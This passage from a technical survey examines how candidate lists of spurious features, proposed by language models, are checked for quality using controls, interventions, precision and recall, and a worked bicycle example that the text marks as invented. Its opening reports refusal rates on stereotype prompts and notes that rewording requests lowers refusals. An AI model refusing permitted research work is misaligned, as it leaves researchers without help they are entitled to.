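Refusal rates also vary widely between models. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024) describes tests in which models were given unfinished questions about social groups to complete. Most models refused fewer than half of the questions, but Llama-2 refused over 70% and Mistral over 60%. Falcon completed all of them.

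The wording of a request also affects whether a model refuses it. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that four Chinese models refused most often when the request contained words such as "bad", "harmful" or "toxic", and that repeating an identical request made refusals less common. *Analyzing the Safety of Japanese Large Language Models in Stereotype-Triggering Prompts* (2025) found that Gemma and Qwen, when prompted in Japanese, refused questions and negative opinions more often than statements and positive opinions. Adila and colleagues call spurious features "harmful" in their paper but leave the word out of their requests, which probably helped them avoid refusals.

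Asking a model what society believes may lead to fewer refusals. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), GPT never refused when the prompt asked how people perceive a group or told it to choose an attribute "based on societal views", but all the models refused some requests to describe an individual from the group. Someone making a candidate list could ask which features people associate with blond hair, then test whether the classifier relies on them.

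Methods that take keywords from images have a related problem, because the model that supplies the words may refuse to describe some people. *VISTA* (2026) compares how often six models refuse to describe pictures of people from five demographic groups. Four of the models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% and 54.4% of the time. If BiasEdit used a model like these two, many faces would have no keywords, more in some groups than in others. That could distort its statistics before the search for spurious features began.

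## How far the quality of a list can be checked

Researchers judge candidate lists with five kinds of check, and each of them can let a bad item through.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Whether an item is core or spurious for the task | Whether the classifier relies on it |
| Recovery of a known or planted cue | Whether the list includes one cue that is certainly there | Whether the other items are right |
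| Gain in worst-group accuracy | Whether correcting for the whole list helped | Which items helped, and whether the rest are wrong |
| Association in data | Whether the feature and the label occur together | Whether the feature is spurious, and whether the classifier relies on it |
| Reliance under intervention | Whether changing the feature changes the prediction | Whether the prediction ought to depend on it |

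Only a person can decide whether an item is core or spurious, because that depends on what the classifier is for. "Superb" passed association tests as a spurious feature of film reviews, though anyone reading the list would have crossed it out. But a reader can't tell from the list whether a particular classifier relies on an item.

People can also check the tools used in the other tests. SpurLens used an object detector to find which pictures contained a cue. For 20 pairs of object and cue, Hosseini and colleagues asked people to label the pictures instead, and recalculated how much the cue helped a chatbot recognise the object. The two sets of results correlated at 0.988, so the detector's mistakes hardly affected which cues looked strongest.

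Intervention gives the most direct evidence that a classifier relies on a feature, although Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property of the input fixed. Most work on class-name requests reports the gain in worst-group accuracy instead of using people or interventions to check the list. This gain is easy to measure on a benchmark but gives little information about the items on the list.

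### What a gain in accuracy shows

During peer review, RoboShot's developers reported results on Waterbirds when the system removes only one item, a pair of contrasting phrases. They did not name the model they tested. The table's first row gives the uncorrected scores of the smaller CLIP model, which they used for most of their side experiments.

| Item removed | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
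|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 80.7% |
| Coastal or inland migration | 26.0% | 76.0% |
| Keratin or water-repellent feathers | 29.3% | 80.8% |
| Eats bugs or mainly fish | 30.2% | 79.6% |
| Lives in watery environments or on land | 52.2% | 86.2% |

Removing habitat alone raised worst-group accuracy by 24 points. Removing any one of the other three items changed it by about two points or less, which could easily be chance. Removing all the spurious items on ChatGPT's list gave 50.4%, slightly less than removing habitat alone, so a poor list can score well because of a single good item.

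The item about feathers is wrong in two ways. All feathers are made of keratin, so keratin doesn't distinguish the two kinds of bird. Water-repellent plumage is part of the bird itself, which makes it closer to a core feature than a spurious one. Removing the item didn't visibly reduce accuracy, so someone who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the mistake.

The same list can also look excellent or harmful depending on the classifier. RoboShot's class-name requests don't mention the classifier, so the list should be equally good for all four models in this table, which shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when Adila and colleagues only removed spurious items and boosted nothing:

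| Model | No correction | Spurious items removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B-32 | 27.9% | 50.4% | +22.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L-14 | 27.3% | 35.8% | +8.5 |
| ALIGN | 50.3% | 41.6% | −8.7 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 59.0% | +23.2 |

A low score doesn't prove that an item is wrong. Removing the known land-or-water cue gave an accuracy of only 31.5% when plain words represented the cue, compared with 55.1% when the averaged embeddings of related terms did. A check based on accuracy would therefore have rejected the plain-word version, even though it named the correct cue.

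Adila and colleagues explain this by saying that a word's embedding also reflects the things that often appear with it in captions. The embedding of "land", for example, contains some sky and some cattle, and averaging over many terms should cancel these extras. To test this, they collected web images of four colours and a square and compared them with the embeddings of the words. Averaging increased the cosine similarity in all five cases, but only by 0.004 to 0.016. This supports the explanation but doesn't account for a jump of almost 24 points.

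The number of items complicates comparisons further. RoboShot may do better with longer lists partly because they are more likely to contain the one item that works. If each item independently has a 10% chance of naming the cue, the chance that a list of n items contains it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 41% for five items and 88% for twenty.

Adila and colleagues also ran an artificial test with 12 spurious, 12 core and 12 neutral directions. Accuracy rose until the lists covered all 12 directions of each kind they targeted, then fell as extra items added noise. In a real embedding nobody knows how many directions of each kind there are, so a user can't tell whether the next item will raise or lower accuracy.

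### Random and irrelevant items

To measure how much of a gain comes from the content of a list, a researcher can run, as a control, the same procedure with items unrelated to the task. Only the difference between the two results counts in favour of the list.

A study from 2023 shows why this matters. Other researchers had improved CLIP by asking GPT-3 to describe each class and adding the descriptions to the class sentences, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words such as "foot loud" and strings of random characters. These were the average accuracies over eight datasets with the smaller CLIP model:

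| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| Descriptions from GPT-3 | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |

The random text worked as well as the descriptions. With two other models, the descriptions did better by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from averaging over many versions of a sentence, whatever the versions contain. Adding the descriptions to random text and a general category such as "food" still raised the score from 59.47% to 60.21%. The researchers recommend random text as a sanity check for later methods that use a language model.

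RoboShot's published experiments include no such check, though some of them need one. The increase from 31.5% to 55.1% came from averaging over many terms, and averaging also helped when Roth and colleagues used nonsense text. Averaging the same number of unrelated terms would show whether it matters that the terms concern land and water.

A list written for another task, such as telling guitars from houses, is a fairer source of irrelevant items than random vectors because its phrases describe real things. Random vectors would be too easy to beat. The smaller CLIP model's embeddings have 512 dimensions, so a random direction holds on average only 1/512, or 0.2%, of an embedding's squared length, and removing it changes almost nothing. The control list should have as many items as the list under test, in phrases of similar length.

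One control list isn't enough, since it could do well or badly by luck. With 99 of them, the p-value is

(1 + number of control lists that do at least as well) / 100

so a real list that beats them all has a p-value of 0.01.

Controls of this kind are rare in work on spurious features. Vitry and colleagues included one when they removed random concepts in their test of gradient probes. SpurLens keeps only the largest of many gaps in recognition, so Hosseini and colleagues built a different control for it. They ranked the pictures at random 16 times, measured the gap between the top and bottom of each ranking, and took the largest. They repeated this procedure 16 times and averaged the largest gaps.

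The table shows the gaps in percentage points. HardImageNet is a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues.

| Chatbot | COCO, strongest listed cue | COCO, random control | HardImageNet, strongest listed cue | HardImageNet, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 9.1 |

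The listed cues produced a larger gap than the control every time, which is good evidence that many of them are real. But on COCO, a meaningless ranking produced a gap more than half as large as the one from the listed cues, so the raw figures overstate the cues' strength.

The control may also be slightly too low. SpurLens started with 32 candidates per object and then filtered some out. If 25 were left, the control should have used the largest of 25 random gaps instead of 16. For normally distributed noise, the expected maximum would then be about 11% larger, which would raise Qwen2-VL's control on HardImageNet from 5.3 to 5.9 and eliminate its lead. The other leads would remain after this correction.

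### Benchmarks with published answers

Recovering a known cue may not be a stricter check than a gain in accuracy, because a language model may have memorized the published answers for Waterbirds and CelebA.

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether language models recall these answers. RoboShot's individual items are weak evidence against pure recall, since a model that only repeated the papers would not be expected to mention migration or feathers. The model could still have recalled the habitat item, which accounted for nearly all of the effect.

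Even without recall, these benchmarks are a narrow test. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* objects that they cover few tasks and few correlations, with the groups and features known beforehand. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best correction methods on one benchmark can do badly on another, and that some benchmarks don't measure performance meaningfully. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. This caution also applies to lists, because a gain on Waterbirds depends on the correction method as well as the items on the list.

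The published answer may also be out of date for a newer classifier. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL whether people in CelebA had blond hair, it was right for 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women. Older classifiers trained on the dataset often scored below 50% on blond men. Listing "gender" would match the published answer but explain little about why Qwen2-VL misses blond hair. Many of its apparent mistakes were on photographs where the hair colour was debatable.

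On Waterbirds, the background still seems to matter. Qwen2-VL correctly classified 96.0% of landbirds on land as not being waterbirds, but only 64.0% of landbirds on water. Hosseini and colleagues warn that the images, made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, look artificial, which could itself cause errors.

Planting a new cue avoids the problem of recall. Parent and colleagues introduced an artificial greyscale bias that no language model could have read about, and SPELUNKA recovered it. But planted cues tend to be cleaner than natural ones, and they are a poor test of requests that supply only class names. If a researcher makes all the guitars grey, the model can't infer this from the word "guitar", so a failure to list it shows only that the model can't see the images.

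A fairer test for class-name requests would use photographs of classes that appear in no benchmark, taken after the language model's training data ends. People could count which features go with which class before requesting a list. For requests that include examples, a test could use a version of Waterbirds that shows each type of bird equally often on land and water, with an added coloured border that correlates with the label. If the model still answered "water", its answer would not be based on the examples.

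### Counting a cue once someone has named it

Checking an item for association used to require labelling thousands of images by hand. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that a model can often label examples for a cue, even when that cue misleads it about the class. They used CLIP for images and Llama 2 for text, without training either on the task. The table compares the models' accuracy at predicting the class and at detecting the cue.

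| Dataset | Label, average | Label, worst group | Cue, average | Cue, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.0% | 59.4% | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 77.7% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| CivilComments | 85.8% | 59.3% | 92.7% | 86.7% |
| MNLI | 84.8% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 92.4% |

(The paper describes the CelebA task as predicting gender, with hair colour as the cue. That is the reverse of the usual task, though the scores look more like those for the usual one.)

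This accuracy is easily enough to measure a strong association. Suppose water appears behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, and the detector reports it in 96% of the pictures that have it and 4% of those that don't. It will report water for 91.4% of waterbirds and 8.6% of landbirds. The difference shrinks from 90 points to about 83, which is still obvious.

The same small error rate makes a much larger share of the labels wrong in a rare group. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land and about 1,060 on water. A detector with a 4% error rate would correctly label 54 of the first group as on land, but would also give that label to 42 of the second, so 44% of the 96 pictures labelled "waterbird on land" would be wrong. Anyone who uses a detector to measure worst-group accuracy should check the small groups by hand, which takes little time because they contain few pictures.

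This noise seems to harm training less than measurement. Setlur and colleagues divided the training images by label and detected cue, then trained a classifier to do well on the worst group. It reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 93.2% using the true groups and 70.7% with ordinary training.

They also tried a cue that had no public labels. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to spot the tube instead of the disease. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labeled 2,400 chest X-rays by whether they showed a drain. A classifier trained normally averaged 76.1% but scored only 51.8% in its worst group. Random mistakes by GPT-4V would tend to shrink a gap like this, but systematic ones could create it, for instance if GPT-4V reported drains more often in poor-quality X-rays. This is hard to rule out without expert labels.

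In all these experiments, people named the cue. Setlur and colleagues leave discovering it to future work, and a candidate list could help with that. A language model can propose 20 features for a few cents, and a detector can then count the ones it recognises. Others, such as a subtle compression artefact, would still need another kind of check.

### Why missing items are harder to find than wrong ones

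*Precision* is the share of listed items that are real cues, and *recall* is the share of real cues that are on the list:

precision = real cues on the list / all items on the list

recall = real cues on the list / all real cues

Testing every item on a list gives its precision. Recall depends on the total number of real cues, which nobody knows for a natural dataset. UNMASK's rules covered six of the eight demographic identities annotated in CivilComments, a recall of 75% against the annotations, but the annotators had recorded only the cues they were already thinking about.

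Hosseini and colleagues say they aimed for precision, not completeness, with SpurLens, and its filters can remove important cues. One filter drops any feature that almost every example of the object has, and such a feature could be the strongest cue of all. Another drops features that people can't separate from the object, and its instructions use a train and a railroad as an example. Railway tracks are an obvious cue for a train classifier, yet this filter would probably remove them before they could be tested. SpurLens also can't test rare cues, because it needs enough pictures with and without each cue, at least 50 of each in its main experiments.

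Comparing lists gives some idea of how much each one misses. On COCO, only 43% of the items proposed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% of those proposed by Qwen2.5 had a close equivalent on GPT-4's list. Hosseini and colleagues reasonably call this a significant overlap, but either model would still have added many candidates to GPT-4's list. Nobody tested how many of those were real cues.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For cues, if one search finds n₁, another finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimated total is

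N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This assumes that a cue found in one search is no more likely to turn up in the other. Two language models trained on much the same text clearly violate the assumption. They would both list water and miss the copyright tag, and the formula would then give a low estimate of the number of cues left to find. It makes more sense to combine a language model's list with a search of the classifier's mistakes.

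Another partial check is how well the listed cues predict the classifier's behavior. SPELUNKA's features predicted it well. Poor predictions suggest that the list is missing something, but good predictions don't prove it complete, because an unlisted cue may usually appear alongside a listed one. For example, a shop's watermark might appear only on pictures with a white background.

### An audit of ten items

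Suppose a magazine uses a classifier to sort photographs into mountain bikes and road bikes. A language model, given only the two class names, lists ten candidate spurious features. This example and its numbers are invented.

1. The auditors merge items that mean the same thing. "Trees" duplicates "forest", which leaves nine.
2. People who know bicycles mark the core features without seeing any test results. A suspension fork and drop handlebars help make a bicycle one type or the other, so seven items remain.
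3. A detector looks for each of the seven in 1,000 photographs of each class, and people check a sample of its answers. With seven tests, an association needs a p-value below 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007.
4. An image editor removes each associated feature from up to 100 new photographs. As a control, it also changes an irrelevant area of the same size. The classifier counts as relying on the feature if the probability of the associated class falls by at least 3 points more than in the control, with a p-value below 0.01.

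The control edits lower the probability by 2 points on average, because any editing disturbs the classifier a little. These are the results:

| Item | Mountain bikes | Road bikes | Fall after removal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 62% | 9% | 18 points | Relies |
| Tarmac | 6% | 71% | 13 points | Relies |
| Tight cycling clothes | 12% | 48% | 9 points | Relies |
| Mud on the bike | 21% | 1% | 3 points | Reliance not shown |
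| Full-face helmet | 8% | 0% | 7 points | Undecided, only 12 photographs |
| Mountains in the background | 24% | 23% | Not tested | No association |
| Male rider | 51% | 50% | Not tested | No association |
| Trees | – | – | – | Duplicate of "forest" |
| Suspension fork | – | – | – | Core feature |
| Drop handlebars | – | – | – | Core feature |

Mud is strongly associated with mountain bikes, but removing it affects the classifier hardly more than the control edit does. Mountains may be on the list only because of the word "mountain", since road cyclists ride past them just as often. Skipping the edits for the last two features saves work, but is risky if the classifier builds on a model like CLIP, which could have learned an association from the web that these photographs don't contain.

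Three of the ten raw items are cues that the classifier has been shown to use, a precision of 30%. Counting only the nine distinct items, precision is 33%, and it would rise to 44% if more photographs showed that the classifier also uses the helmet. An audit should state which figure it reports. It should also put an irrelevant list through the same steps, because if several of those items passed, the tests would be too lenient.

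To estimate recall, the auditors search the classifier's mistakes without looking at the list. They find four cues that pass the same tests, which are forest, tarmac, a white studio background on road bikes and a photo agency's logo on mountain bikes. The two searches found five different cues in total, three of which were on the list, so recall is at most 60% if the helmet is left out. Both searches found two of the cues, so the fish formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cues and a recall of 50%. This estimate is probably still too high, because forest and tarmac fill much of the picture and almost any search would find them.

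If the magazine had skipped the audit and removed all ten items, it would have deleted the fork and the handlebars and left the logo in place.
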